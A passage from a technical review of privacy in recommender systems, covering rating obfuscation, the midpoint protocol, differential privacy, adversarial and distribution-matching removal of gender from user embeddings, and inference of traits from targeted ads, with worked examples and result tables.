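| Forge 10 in the second and 20 in the third | 70, 30, 30 | 0.04 |
| Do both | 40, 30, 30 | 0 |

Parra-Arnau and colleagues proved which changes are best for any given number of suppressed and forged ratings. The user divides the share of her ratings in each category by the population's share, which gives 1.75, 0.67 and 0.33 in the example. She suppresses ratings in the category with the highest ratio until that ratio equals the next highest, then suppresses ratings in both categories so that their ratios fall together. She forges ratings in the category with the lowest ratio until it equals the next lowest, then in both so that their ratios rise together. In the example, the first category still has the highest ratio after 30 suppressions, so all 30 should come from that category.

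Matching the population exactly takes far more changes if she uses only one of the two methods. She would have to suppress two thirds of her actions, leaving about 13, 10 and 10, or forge 75 new ones.

In a test on ten million MovieLens ratings in 19 genres, divergence fell by a median of 74% when users suppressed 5% of their ratings and forged another 5%. To reach zero divergence, users would have had to suppress 63% of their ratings on average, or forge 3.45 ratings for every real one. For 95% of users, suppression alone took fewer changes than forgery alone.

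These figures cover only the 4,099 users, about 6% of the total, who had rated at least one film in every genre. These users presumably have broader tastes than most. Someone who has never rated a western can't match the population by suppression, because removing ratings can't add one for a western. The study also counts altered ratings but doesn't measure how much worse the recommendations become.

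The proof of optimality assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the changes, or ignores them. An attacker who knows the method might notice the changes, because the best strategy sets several categories to exactly the population's proportions, and few real people have tastes that match the average so precisely.

### Why an average profile can still reveal a trait

Hiding unusual interests doesn't necessarily hide a trait. Suppose half the population has the trait, and the first category in the example is equally popular with everyone. People with the trait have 40% of their actions in the second category and 20% in the third, and people without it have the reverse. The population's shares are still 40%, 30% and 30%.

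Each of the user's actions in the second category doubles the odds that she has the trait, and each one in the third halves them. If the actions are treated as independent, her 20 actions in the second category and 10 in the third make the odds 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. Suppressing 30 actions in the first category lowers the divergence from 0.20 to 0.08 but doesn't change these odds. Suppressing 10 actions in the second category instead would make the odds even, but it would also make her profile look more unusual, raising the divergence to 0.30.

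*Privacy-Enhancing Technologies and Metrics in Personalized Information Systems*, a survey by Parra-Arnau, Rebollo-Monedero and Forné, matches the privacy measure to the attacker's goal. If the attacker looks for unusual people, the suitable measure is how far a user's profile diverges from the population's. If the attacker wants to sort people into a sensitive group, the survey proposes measuring the divergence from that group's profile, which the user wants to be large. *On Content-Based Recommendation and User Privacy in Social-Tagging Systems* (2016) likewise calls divergence from the population a measure of anonymity, not privacy.

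Moving users as far as possible from the sensitive group would bring back BlurMe's problem, though. If a user ends up further from the group than ordinary people without the trait, a retrained attacker can use that distance as a clue. A trait stays hidden from an attacker who knows the defence only if the records of people with and without the trait look alike.

### Subtracting the trait from each rating

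Ioannidis and colleagues designed a protocol to achieve this for star ratings. A service has ratings from people who have disclosed a trait, such as gender, and wants to serve a new user who keeps it private. It models each rating as:

rating = x · v + x₀v₀ + noise

Here x is the user's list of taste numbers, v is the film's, and x · v combines them as in the example of Joe and *Titanic*. The trait x₀ is +1 or −1, say +1 for women and −1 for men. The number v₀ is half the gap between women's and men's average ratings of the film.

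If the user sends her real ratings, the service can infer her gender by fitting the model once with x₀ = +1 and once with x₀ = −1 and seeing which fits better. If the service instead publishes all its film numbers, she can work out her own tastes without revealing anything about her gender, but the service gives away what it sells. Ioannidis and colleagues therefore also measure how much the service has to disclose, which earlier work on privacy and accuracy had left out.

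In the midpoint protocol, the service publishes only v₀ for each film it asks about. The user subtracts x₀v₀ from each rating and sends the result, and the service estimates the user's tastes from these adjusted ratings. If women give a film 4 stars on average and men give it 3, v₀ is half the difference, or 0.5. A woman (x₀ = 1) who would give the film 5 stars sends 4.5, and so does a man (x₀ = −1) who would give it 4.

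They proved three results about the protocol:

- **Privacy:** The adjusted rating equals x · v plus noise, so it no longer depends on x₀. No attacker can learn the trait from it, including one who knows the protocol.
- **Accuracy:** No other protocol that hides the trait perfectly gives a more accurate estimate of the user's tastes in the worst case.
- **Disclosure:** Any perfectly private protocol that discloses less than the v₀ values is strictly less accurate.

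To prove the accuracy result, suppose there were a better protocol that also hid the trait. The service could take the midpoint ratings, add v₀ back to each as though every user were a woman, and run the better protocol on the result. This restores the real ratings for women but gives the wrong ones for men. The estimate of x is still just as good, because the better protocol's output has the same distribution for a man and a woman with the same tastes. The service can therefore do as well with the midpoint ratings as with any other protocol that hides the trait.

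The disclosure result holds because a user can't subtract a gap she doesn't know. If two films have different gaps but the service describes them identically, she has to blur her rating enough to cover both. In the proof's worst case, the service then can't distinguish between users with arbitrarily different tastes, and its error has no upper limit. The model puts no limits on taste numbers, so this worst case exaggerates the loss on a real five-star scale.

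### What the guarantee assumes

The privacy result requires the trait to affect ratings only by shifting them up or down by v₀. Suppose women all give a horror film 3 stars, while half of men give it 5 and half give it 1. Both averages are 3, so v₀ is zero, nobody changes their rating, and anyone who sends a 5 is revealed as a man. The guarantee fails here because it requires the remaining tastes x to be unrelated to gender.

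The service must also have no other information about the trait, such as the user's first name. Every user has to rate all the films the service asks about, because otherwise the choice of films can reveal gender, as Strucks found on MovieLens.

For users who have seen only some of the films, Ioannidis and colleagues add a second step, sub-sampling. The service also publishes, for each film, how much more often one group rates it than the other. People in the group that rates a film more often then leave it out of their records at random, just often enough for it to appear equally often in both groups' records. Escobedo and colleagues' random removal only partly achieves this balance.

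The proof for this version assumes that, among people with the same trait, having seen one film doesn't change the chance of having seen another, but real choices cluster. If women who had seen one Jane Austen film had usually seen three, while men who had seen one had seen no others, balancing each film separately would still leave the combination as a clue to a viewer's gender.

### Results on film and television ratings

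In a test on 365 people who had rated nearly all of 50 television shows, the basic protocol brought the attackers' AUC for both gender and political party to around 0.5, while the error in predicted ratings rose by 2%. Replacing every rating with the show's average also hid the traits but increased the error by about 9%.

On MovieLens and Flixster, where most people have rated only a small part of the catalogue, the basic protocol worked only against the attacker that ignored which films a person had rated. Sub-sampling alone failed against that attacker, which could still use the star ratings and reached an AUC of 0.69–0.71. Combining the two steps reduced every attacker's AUC to 0.50–0.55 and raised the prediction error by at most 5%. For gender on MovieLens, the AUC of logistic regression fell from 0.82 to 0.54. A typical user withheld 23% of their ratings on MovieLens and 10% on Flixster.

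The adjusted ratings can be fractions such as 4.5, or fall outside the 1-to-5 scale. A version that randomly rounds fractions up or down and limits ratings to that scale worked almost as well.

The experiments tested only attackers that had not been retrained on adjusted ratings. Ioannidis and colleagues take the failure of a flexible, non-linear classifier as evidence that little information about the trait remained. But this classifier had learned from data that still contained the gaps between men's and women's average ratings, and it may have relied mostly on those. A classifier trained on adjusted ratings would have had to use whatever signals were left, such as the split over the horror film or the cluster of Austen films. The proof covers retrained attackers only if people rate films as the model assumes, and testing such a classifier would have shown how far real ratings depart from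 that assumption.

Benhamouda and Joye (2018), in *How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems*, list other drawbacks. The protocol hides only traits chosen in advance, and a user may not know which of her traits are at risk. The service also needs other people to disclose the trait so that it can calculate v₀. Such disclosures are easy to get for gender, but few people would tell a film service that they were addicted to drugs.

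A cryptographic alternative lets the user learn the numbers that describe her tastes while the service learns only how many ratings she used. She encrypts her ratings in a form that the service can calculate with but can't read. Another technique, oblivious transfer, lets her fetch the results for the films she has rated without showing the service which films they are, so the method hides every trait at once.

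However, the calculation requires a lot of computing. With ten ratings, a catalogue of 100 items and eight taste numbers, the user's part took under two seconds on a laptop and the service's part took up to 150 seconds. The service's work grows in proportion to the size of the catalogue, so the 3,706 films in MovieLens-1m would take about an hour and a half for each new user, though many processors could share the work. The user must also avoid revealing the trait afterwards, for example by clicking on the films that the private calculation recommends.

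### The loss of accuracy that no method can avoid

The midpoint protocol loses some accuracy because v₀ helps to predict ratings. The same happens with any method if the outcome being predicted depends on the trait. Suppose 80% of women and 40% of men would enjoy a certain film, and the original data predict perfectly who would. Once a method makes the data independent of gender, any recommender using only the altered data must recommend the film to the same share of women as of men.

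If that share is 60%, the recommender is wrong about at least 20% of women and 20% of men. If it is 80%, the recommender could be right about every woman but must be wrong about at least 40% of men. For any share, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points, the gap between the groups. This minimum applies to any algorithm, because the argument uses only the fact that the data are the same for both groups.

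Allowing some inference lowers the minimum loss. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, define an attacker's advantage as the difference between how often it answers "woman" for women and for men. An advantage of zero corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.5, and an advantage of 0.2 to 0.6. The recommendation itself could serve as a guess at gender, so the shares of women and men who get it can't differ by more than the best attacker's advantage. Therefore:

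error for women + error for men ≥ gap between the groups − attacker's advantage

With a gap of 0.4 and an advantage of 0.2, the errors must still add up to at least 0.2.

Zhao and colleagues proved a similar bound using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that ranges from 0 to 1. In the film example with perfect hiding, their formula guarantees only that the errors add up to at least 0.06. The simpler argument gives a much stronger bound here, but both show that hiding and prediction cannot both be perfect when the groups differ in what is being predicted.

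The loss of accuracy can be small if the trait matters little for the prediction. Suppose a service's typical error is 0.9 stars, and women and men differ by 0.3 stars in their average rating of a film. Ignoring gender raises the typical error only to about 0.91. If they differ by a whole star, the error rises to about 1.03. This may be why several methods in earlier sections hid part of a trait with little measured loss of accuracy. Even when the average loss is small, it could be large for the films on which the groups differ most.

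The limit also applies only to whoever receives the altered data. A user knows her own gender, so she can put the missing part back. If the service publishes v₀ for the films it recommends, she can add it to each predicted rating on her own device, and the service never sees the result.

### Finding the best trade-off

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz (2012), in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference*, showed how to calculate the best possible compromise. They measure leakage by how much the released data change an attacker's estimate of the trait. This is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it compares the attacker's estimates before and after seeing the data, not the user's interests with the population's. If a trait is equally likely to be present or absent, and the released data always let the attacker guess it with 80% confidence, the leakage is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1 bit.

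The user sets a limit on how much the data may change on average, such as no more than three altered Likes. The method then looks for the randomised rule for altering the data that leaks least about the trait within that limit. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz proved that this is a convex problem, so standard software can find the best solution without getting stuck at one that is only locally best. They assume that the attacker already knows both the rule and how the trait relates to the data, so the attacker would gain nothing by retraining. Average leakage can be low even when the data completely expose a few people, so they also show how to limit the leakage from the single most revealing release.

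The defender needs to know how the trait relates to every possible record, which is difficult when there are many pages. With ten pages, a user can have 1,024 different sets of Likes, and a rule for randomly changing one set into another must specify about a million probabilities. Each additional page quadruples that number. For the 115,326 pages in Goethals and colleagues' data, a defender would have to group the pages or approximate the relationships. The solution would then be optimal only for the simplified data.

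Estimating the guarantee from data can also weaken it. Zhao and colleagues proved that if the altered data leave enough uncertainty about the trait, every attacker must have at least a certain error rate. This bound is cautious, guaranteeing only 19% errors even when the data hide an evenly split trait perfectly and any attacker would be wrong half the time. But in their experiments, they estimated the remaining uncertainty from the best attacker they had trained. A stronger attacker might have been less uncertain, so the guarantees they report are only estimates.

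### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is probably the best-known mathematical guarantee in this field, but it protects against something else. In its usual central form, people give their real data to an organisation they trust, which publishes statistics or a trained model after adding random noise. The guarantee compares two databases that differ in one person's record. For every possible set of published results:

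probability with one database ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, changing one person's record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. For example, the organisation can publish how many users like a page after adding random noise of typical size 1/ε, or about ten users. Nobody can then reliably tell from the count whether a particular person is included.

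Adding noise to the counts doesn't prevent anyone from learning how Likes relate to a trait. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 users have the trait, and a page is Liked by 1,500 of them (30%) and 9,500 of the others (10%). If noise shifts each of these counts by about 20, Likes for the page still appear almost exactly three times as common among people with the trait. An attacker can apply that ratio to anyone whose Likes are visible. A user with five such Likes still has an estimated 93% chance of having the trait, and the estimate would be the same if her record had never been in the database.

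Differential privacy ensures that a user's record makes almost no difference to the published statistics. Her private traits can still be inferred by combining her own Likes with a pattern in other people's data. Adding noise to the statistics doesn't remove that pattern, and neither does deleting the field that states the trait.

If people's records are closely related, even the published statistic can reveal their traits. Du Pin Calmon and Fawaz proved that for any ε, however small, a differentially private result can leak an arbitrarily large amount of information about some database. Suppose a database covers 100 relatives who either all carry a gene or all lack it, so the true count is 0 or 100. At ε = 0.1, the noise added to the count is typically about ten, and an attacker who picks the nearer of the two possible counts correctly infers everyone's status more than 99% of the time.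 The guarantee still holds because changing one record would shift the count by only one.

du Pin Calmon and Fawaz acknowledge that differential privacy has a practical advantage over their own method, because it works without any knowledge of how traits and data are related. They also define a stronger guarantee, which limits how far any published result can change the estimate of the private data, but call it unwieldy.

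Local differential privacy can limit inference by adding noise to each person's data before anyone else receives it. If the guarantee covers a user's whole record at ε = 1, seeing the released record can multiply an attacker's odds that the user has a given trait by at most 2.7. For a trait that 5% of people have, the attacker's estimate could then rise to at most 12.5%. But if the guarantee covers each rating separately, the protection weakens as ratings accumulate. One hundred ratings at ε = 0.1 each could multiply the odds by up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. This helps explain why the attacker in Müllner and colleagues' study could still infer gender after random ratings had replaced nearly half of the real ones.

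Noise that protects a whole record also destroys much of its useful information, because it doesn't target a particular trait. Zhao and colleagues tested this by predicting income from census data while hiding gender, age or education, and by classifying gender in face photographs while hiding age or ethnicity. They tried local noise and differentially private training, which adds noise while a model learns. The noise either ruined both the wanted and unwanted predictions or was too weak to prevent either. Methods that trained a model to remove one chosen trait gave a better compromise.

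## Removing a trait from a recommender's learned user profiles

Several methods remove one chosen trait from a recommender by altering its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent users, while leaving users' records unchanged. Someone who steals the embeddings, or a partner company that receives them, should then be unable to infer the trait from them.

### How an embedding comes to encode gender

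As in the Netflix ratings, numbers in a user's embedding that help predict which films they watch also tend to separate men from women, even if the model never receives a gender field. Suppose one number is high for people who watch Jane Austen adaptations and low for people who watch war films. If it averages 0.4 for women and −0.4 for men, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group, a cutoff at zero classifies about 79% of each group correctly.

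Deleting data and retraining doesn't remove a trait such as gender from user profiles. "Machine unlearning" usually means making a model forget part of its training data, and success is judged against a model retrained without that data. But as *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) explains, gender was never in the training data, so a retrained model will encode it again. Without a correct model for comparison, researchers can judge success only by trying to infer gender from the embeddings, and a weak attack can make a failed removal look complete.

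### Training the recommender against an adversary

Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, worked with MultVAE, the recommender that compresses each record and reconstructs it. An encoder f turns a user's record x into an embedding z, and a decoder g turns z into predictions of what the user likes. The researchers added a second network, the adversary h, which learns to predict the user's gender y from z. They trained all three together:

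minimise over f and g, maximise over h: L_rec(x) − L_adv(x, y)

L_rec measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the record, and includes a penalty that keeps the embeddings close to a standard bell curve. L_adv is the adversary's error, calculated as −ln of the probability it gives to the user's true gender. This error is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%. Training the adversary makes L_adv smaller. Training the encoder and decoder makes L_rec smaller and L_adv larger, so the encoder learns embeddings that are good for recommending films but bad for predicting gender.

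BlurMe's reversal problem doesn't arise in the same way. If the encoder made women's profiles look like men's, the adversary would learn to reverse its predictions, so the encoder would gain nothing.

A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. Training sends corrections backwards through the network, and the adversary's corrections would normally make gender easier to predict. The layer multiplies them by −λ before they reach the encoder, so they push the encoder to make gender harder to predict. A larger λ gives removing gender more weight relative to recommendation.

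The researchers tested this on MovieLens-1m and on LFM-2b-DemoBias, which contains listening records from 19,972 people, 78% of them men. After training the recommender, they froze it and trained a new network to infer gender from its embeddings. This network is a retrained attacker, like the others in this section.

| Data | Model | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Ordinary, at its best | 0.707 | 0.621 |
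| MovieLens | Ordinary, after full training | 0.693 | 0.591 |
| MovieLens | Adversarial | 0.572 | 0.593 |
| LFM-2b | Ordinary, at its best | 0.717 | 0.211 |
| LFM-2b | Ordinary, after full training | 0.717 | 0.206 |
| LFM-2b | Adversarial | 0.609 | 0.206 |

Adversarial training removed about two thirds of the attacker's advantage over guessing on MovieLens and half on LFM-2b. NDCG fell by 4.5% and 2.4% compared with the best ordinary model. Ganhör and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to the length of training. The adversary did worst late in training, when even an ordinary model has begun to overfit. The adversarial model was no worse than an ordinary model trained for equally long. But a platform that didn't want to remove gender would stop training at the best point, so removing gender still lowers the quality of its recommendations.

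### Why a new attacker beats the adversary

On MovieLens, the adversary's balanced accuracy fell close to 0.5 during training, which suggested that little trace of gender remained. The new attackers consistently predicted gender better than the adversary did. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had already found this gap in networks that classify tweets. One of their networks learned to classify tweets as positive or negative while an adversary tried to predict whether the author was Black or white. The race labels were estimated from location and wording. Half of the tweets came from each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

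The defence removed some of the signal, but much less than the adversary's score suggested. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time. A new attacker with the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any defence, the figure was 64.5%.

One likely reason is that the adversary has to learn from embeddings that keep changing. When it finds a clue, the encoder changes that clue, and the information may survive in a form the adversary has not yet learned to use. A new attacker can train for as long as necessary on embeddings that no longer change. Elazar and Goldberg also found that the tweets the attackers consistently got right tended to contain rarer words, which may have appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide what they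 reveal. Rarely watched films could cause the same problem in a recommender.

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. Using five adversaries at once brought the new attacker's accuracy down to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting worked best on every task. The paper concludes that nobody should trust the adversary's score without checking it against a separately trained attacker.

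### Matching the groups after training

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, start from a finished recommender and don't need its training data. They need only the model and each user's trait. Their method adjusts the user embeddings θ to reduce a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = ℓᵤ + αℓᵣ

The first loss, ℓᵤ, measures how easy the groups are to tell apart, the second measures how much the recommendations have changed, and α sets the balance between them.

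For two groups, ℓᵤ is the squared "maximum mean discrepancy". It uses a similarity κ that is 1 for two identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones:

ℓᵤ = average κ(woman, woman) + average κ(man, man) − 2 × average κ(woman, man)

If pairs of women have an average similarity of 0.6, pairs of men also 0.6, and mixed pairs 0.4, the loss is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.4. If the groups overlap so completely that all three averages are equal, the loss is zero. Unlike a comparison of the groups' average profiles, this measure also responds to differences in their shape and spread.

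Comparing every pair of groups becomes slow for traits with more values, so the method compares each group with a sample of all users. Eight countries then need eight comparisons instead of 28.

Reducing ℓᵤ alone would ruin the recommendations. The second loss therefore uses each user's original top 20 items. If s is an item's new predicted score, then

ℓᵣ = sum of max(0, s(next item) − s(item) + margin) + sum of max(0, s(unlisted item) − s(item) + margin)

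The first sum penalises changes in the order of the list, and the second penalises items that were not on the list for coming too close to those that were. With a margin of 0.025, two neighbours that now score 0.70 and 0.69 add a penalty of 0.015, because the gap of 0.01 between them is 0.015 less than the margin. An earlier version of the method penalised the distance each embedding moved. When the researchers added random noise to embeddings 300 times, the distance penalty had a correlation of only −0.26 with the similarity of the old and new lists, compared with −0.77 for the new loss.

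The margin is meant to be smaller for similar items, but at the published setting it varies by only about 0.1%, so this refinement must have had almost no effect.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with adversarial training, which they adapted to two other recommenders. The attacker was a small neural network trained on the embeddings and traits of 80% of the users and tested on the rest. The table gives the attacker's balanced accuracy for a recommender based on matrix factorisation. The KuaiSAR dataset comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which disguised the meaning of the user features.

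| Data and trait | Guessing | No defence | Adversarial | Matching | NDCG change, adversarial | NDCG change, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1m, gender | 0.500 | 0.760 | 0.555 | 0.504 | −5% | −1% |
| MovieLens-1m, three age bands | 0.333 | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.333 | −8% | −2% |
| LFM-2b, gender | 0.500 | 0.691 | 0.544 | 0.507 | −3% | 0% |
| LFM-2b, eight countries | 0.125 | 0.426 | 0.143 | 0.125 | −11% | −7% |
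| KuaiSAR, two-valued feature | 0.500 | 0.824 | 0.599 | 0.559 | −6% | −4% |

For gender on MovieLens, adversarial training left about a fifth of the attacker's advantage over guessing, while matching left about 1%. Matching was less complete on KuaiSAR, where almost a fifth of the advantage remained. It preserved recommendations better than adversarial training in every comparison and was faster, taking 73 seconds instead of 21 minutes to remove age on MovieLens.

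The researchers then tried other attackers on the MovieLens gender data, including decision trees, support vector machines and networks with one to four layers, which is a broader test than most defences have had. The attackers' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.46 to 0.51 after matching and from 0.53 to 0.56 after adversarial training.

### Reasons to doubt that the trait is gone

The perfect result for age is weaker evidence of removal than it looks. The attacker was right about 57% of users, which is what it would get by putting everyone in the largest age band, those under 35. Guessing the same band for everyone gives a balanced accuracy of exactly one third, even if the embeddings still contain some information about age. The study doesn't report AUC, which could reveal that information.

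The same explanation may apply to RAID, which Feng and colleagues designed to match the groups during training. RAID calculates a distribution midway between the groups and moves each group towards it, with a term that stops the embeddings from collapsing into a single point. On MovieLens, the attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender was 0.500 for all three recommenders tested, compared with 0.52–0.61 after adversarial training. Such uniform scores suggest that the attacker predicted the same gender for every user.

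The two losses also conflict. A recommender calculates a user's list from that user's embedding and the item embeddings, which are the same for everyone. If the user embeddings contained no information about gender, the lists couldn't contain any either. Yet ℓᵣ pulls each list towards the original, which presumably reflected differences between men's and women's tastes. Either the lists changed more than the small drop in NDCG suggests, or some information about gender remained. The first is possible because the test used only one held-out film per user. An attack on lists from the altered model would help to settle this, but Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked only the embeddings.

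### What happened when researchers repeated the tests

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, reran two methods that they had published in 2023. One was the earlier version of distribution matching, and the other compared individual users instead of whole groups. They used two attackers, a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. These are the AUCs for gender on MovieLens-1m:

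| Defence | Matrix factorisation, network | Matrix factorisation, XGBoost | LightGCN, network | LightGCN, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Adversarial training | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Matching distributions | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Matching individual users | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Matching individual users failed badly. On the smaller MovieLens-100K set, it reduced the neural network's predictions of gender to chance (AUC 0.498), but it raised XGBoost's AUC to 0.9997, from 0.71 without any defence. Anyone running XGBoost, which is free and widely used, could therefore infer gender almost perfectly.

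The likely cause is that the changes depend on each user's gender, which is also why BlurMe failed. Suppose the method moves one number in every woman's embedding to within 0.001 of 0.5, while the men's values remain spread between 0 and 1. Both groups average 0.5, and a network that draws smooth boundaries could easily miss the difference. But a decision tree can find nearly all the women with just two cutoffs, one just below 0.5 and one just above.

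Matching distributions did better but didn't reliably remove gender. With LightGCN, the network still predicted gender with an AUC of 0.72 and 66% accuracy on what appears to be an evenly balanced sample. The 2024 study reported a balanced accuracy of 0.51 for the same method, recommender and data set. The reproduction doesn't explain the difference.

The AUC of 0.39 is also worrying, since reversing the ranking would give 0.61. It is surprising too, because the attacker trained on the altered embeddings. This may be because the method makes the groups match across all users, including those the attacker is later tested on. Suppose one number in the embedding averages zero for 100 women and for 100 men. If the 80 women whose gender the attacker knows average 0.01, the other 20 must average −0.04, and the reverse may hold for the men. The attacker then learns that high values indicate women,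 and is wrong more often than right about everyone else. In the reproduction, AUCs well below 0.5 occurred only for methods that match distributions, which fits this explanation.

### Removing several traits at once

Users may want to hide their age and occupation as well as their gender. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extended adversarial training to several traits. In *LEGO* (2025), Yu, Fang and colleagues argued that the adversaries can pull the embeddings in conflicting directions, and that removing traits one after another can bring back one already removed.

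LEGO makes a separate copy of the embeddings for each trait. It changes each copy to reduce the mutual information between the embeddings and that trait, while limiting how far the embeddings can move. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. LEGO then takes a weighted average of the copies. When a user group asks to hide another trait, the platform can add a copy and recalculate the weights without starting again.

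The weakness of averaging is that the copy without gender still contains age, and vice versa. Yu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse averaging is than removing all the traits together, but that limit does not apply to what an attacker can infer. Removing gender and age from a neural recommender on MovieLens-1m lowered the attackers' average balanced accuracy only from 0.72 to 0.56, when guessing would score 0.5 or less.

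The LEGO paper also tested older methods. With LightGCN on MovieLens-1m, distribution matching lowered the balanced accuracy of predicting gender from 0.71 to 0.49, but it varied widely between runs, and NDCG fell by 35%. The 2024 study had reported a loss of less than 1% for the same combination. Adversarial training left balanced accuracy at 0.64 and cut NDCG by about half, while LEGO reached 0.51 with a 2% loss in NDCG. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, so the comparison probably overstates LEGO's advantage. Results also differ so much between studies that a platform would have to test any of these methods on its own system.

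### Recommenders built on language models

A recommender built on a language model takes a user's history as a text prompt and generates the next recommendation. Here too, the model's embedding of the prompt can encode gender even when the prompt doesn't mention it. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026) notes that language models can also infer gender or age from names, pronouns and writing style.

Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, adapted a small Llama model to recommend films from lists of film numbers. They removed traits by projection. A simple classifier learns to predict gender from the embedding, and its weights define a direction along which men and women differ. The method removes that direction, trains another classifier on what is left and repeats. If W holds the weights of all the classifiers,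 the projection is

P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W

where I leaves an embedding unchanged and the second term subtracts the directions in W. An embedding of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4) if gender lies along the first number.

Simple classifiers miss complicated patterns across several numbers, so Cui and colleagues first add 4,096 random features calculated from the embedding. But the language model can't use these features, so the method keeps only the part of P that applies to the original numbers. That part generally shrinks a direction without removing it. If a classifier has a weight of 0.6 on an original number and 0.8 on an added feature, the retained part multiplies the original number by 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, and an attacker could scale it back up.

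On MovieLens, the defence reduced the gap between the attacker's AUC for gender and 0.5, the level of random guessing, from 0.219 to 0.009. But it also made recommendations much less accurate, and the share of tests in which the model ranked the right film first among 100 fell from 58.0% to 39.7%.

When the researchers removed gender, age and occupation together, that share was 56.1%, and the average distance from 0.5 was 0.002. Hiding three traits should harm recommendations at least as much as hiding one. The recommendations were probably better mainly because this version adds trainable parts to restore accuracy. It also splits the removal among the traits, so with equal weights it applies each projection at a third of full strength. Removing each trait only partially makes the near-perfect privacy score hard to explain. The only attacker was a two-layer neural network, and in the 2025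 reproduction that kind of network missed what XGBoost found.

Cleaning the embedding also does not remove personal details written into the prompt. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) reports attacks that reconstruct such prompts, including users' profiles.

### Who is protected from whom

All these methods assume an attacker who has the embeddings but not the records behind them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues state that they protect the trained model, not the information implicit in the original interactions. The attacker could be a thief who copied only the model, or a partner that uses the embeddings to build its own product. Within a company, removal could also keep an advertising team from accidentally using gender when it reuses the film team's embeddings.

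Removing the trait from the profiles does not restrict the platform, which still has the records and can train an ordinary recommender on them at any time. As with PerBlur and SBO, the platform also needs to know or estimate users' traits, in this case to provide labels for an adversary or to define the groups to match.

Users can't remove the trait themselves, because that requires everyone's embeddings, and they can't check whether the platform has removed it. Someone who distrusts the platform benefits more from changing their data before sending it, as AttriGuard does.

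A cooperative platform has to choose whether to cover all users or only those who ask. Chen, Zhang and colleagues alter the embeddings of all users and leave the second option for future work. That option would let people decide for themselves, but if the altered embeddings were recognisable, an attacker could tell which users wanted to hide a trait. The groups also match only for the users included when the platform ran the method, so it would have to run the method again as people joined and tastes changed, and test each result with attackers that the method was not designed to defeat.

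## Inferring traits from the ads and recommendations people receive

Platforms choose ads and recommendations to suit each user, so anyone who sees enough of them can infer that user's traits. An attacker may therefore not need the user's Likes or embedding.

Suppose a man hides every Like that suggests he has diabetes. The platform still chooses his ads from the rest of his data, and he gets four food and health ads that each reach people with diabetes twice as often as other people. If 10% of users have diabetes and the four ads are independent, someone who sees all four can infer a 64% chance that he has diabetes, even if none of the ads mentions it.

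As with embeddings, the ads can reveal a trait only if the data used to target them still contain some trace of it. That trace may come from Likes the user left visible or from a customer list an advertiser uploaded.

In *Betrayed by Your Ads!*, Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran (2012) describe their study as the first to measure how much targeted ads reveal about the people who receive them. They had Google build interest profiles from the browsing histories of 40 volunteers, then tried to reconstruct the profiles from the ads Google showed on other websites. About 79% of the interests they inferred were correct, and they recovered up to 58% of a profile. They also considered people who do personal browsing at home and work browsing at the office, where an employer might learn from the ads that an employee is looking for another job.

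Meng, Ding and colleagues (2016), in *The Price of Free*, moved from interests to personal traits. They trained classifiers on the ads that 217 people saw in phone apps and a partial list of their installed apps. The best classifier got gender right 75% of the time and political affiliation (independent or not) 59% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 56% and 50%, so the ads did seem to reveal something about both traits. Meng and colleagues added this comparison because their first one, with random guessing, made ethnicity look very exposed. The classifier got ethnicity right about 75% of the time, against 20% for a random guess among five groups, but about 75% of the participants were white, so always answering "white" would have done as well.

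### What 435,000 Facebook ads revealed

Those classifiers had to be trained on labelled examples. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, instead used general-purpose language models without training them for the task. They used 435,314 ad impressions from 891 Australian Facebook users, who had volunteered their ads for research and answered questions about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a description of each ad and estimated six traits from the ads in each browsing session. It then combined its output for all of a user's sessions into one profile. The average session had about seven ads, and the average user had 72 sessions.

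The table compares the model's accuracy with two ways of guessing that don't use the ads. The first, which the study uses, always gives the most common answer in Australian census or election data. The second always gives the most common answer among the study's participants, which this report calculated from the make-up of the sample. The whole-history figures are for a version of the model that also received some background on Australia.

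| Trait | One session | Whole history | Most common answer in Australia | Most common answer in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 59% | 76% | 36% | 64% |
| Age, seven bands | 20% | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Employment | 48% | 62% | 57% | 57% |
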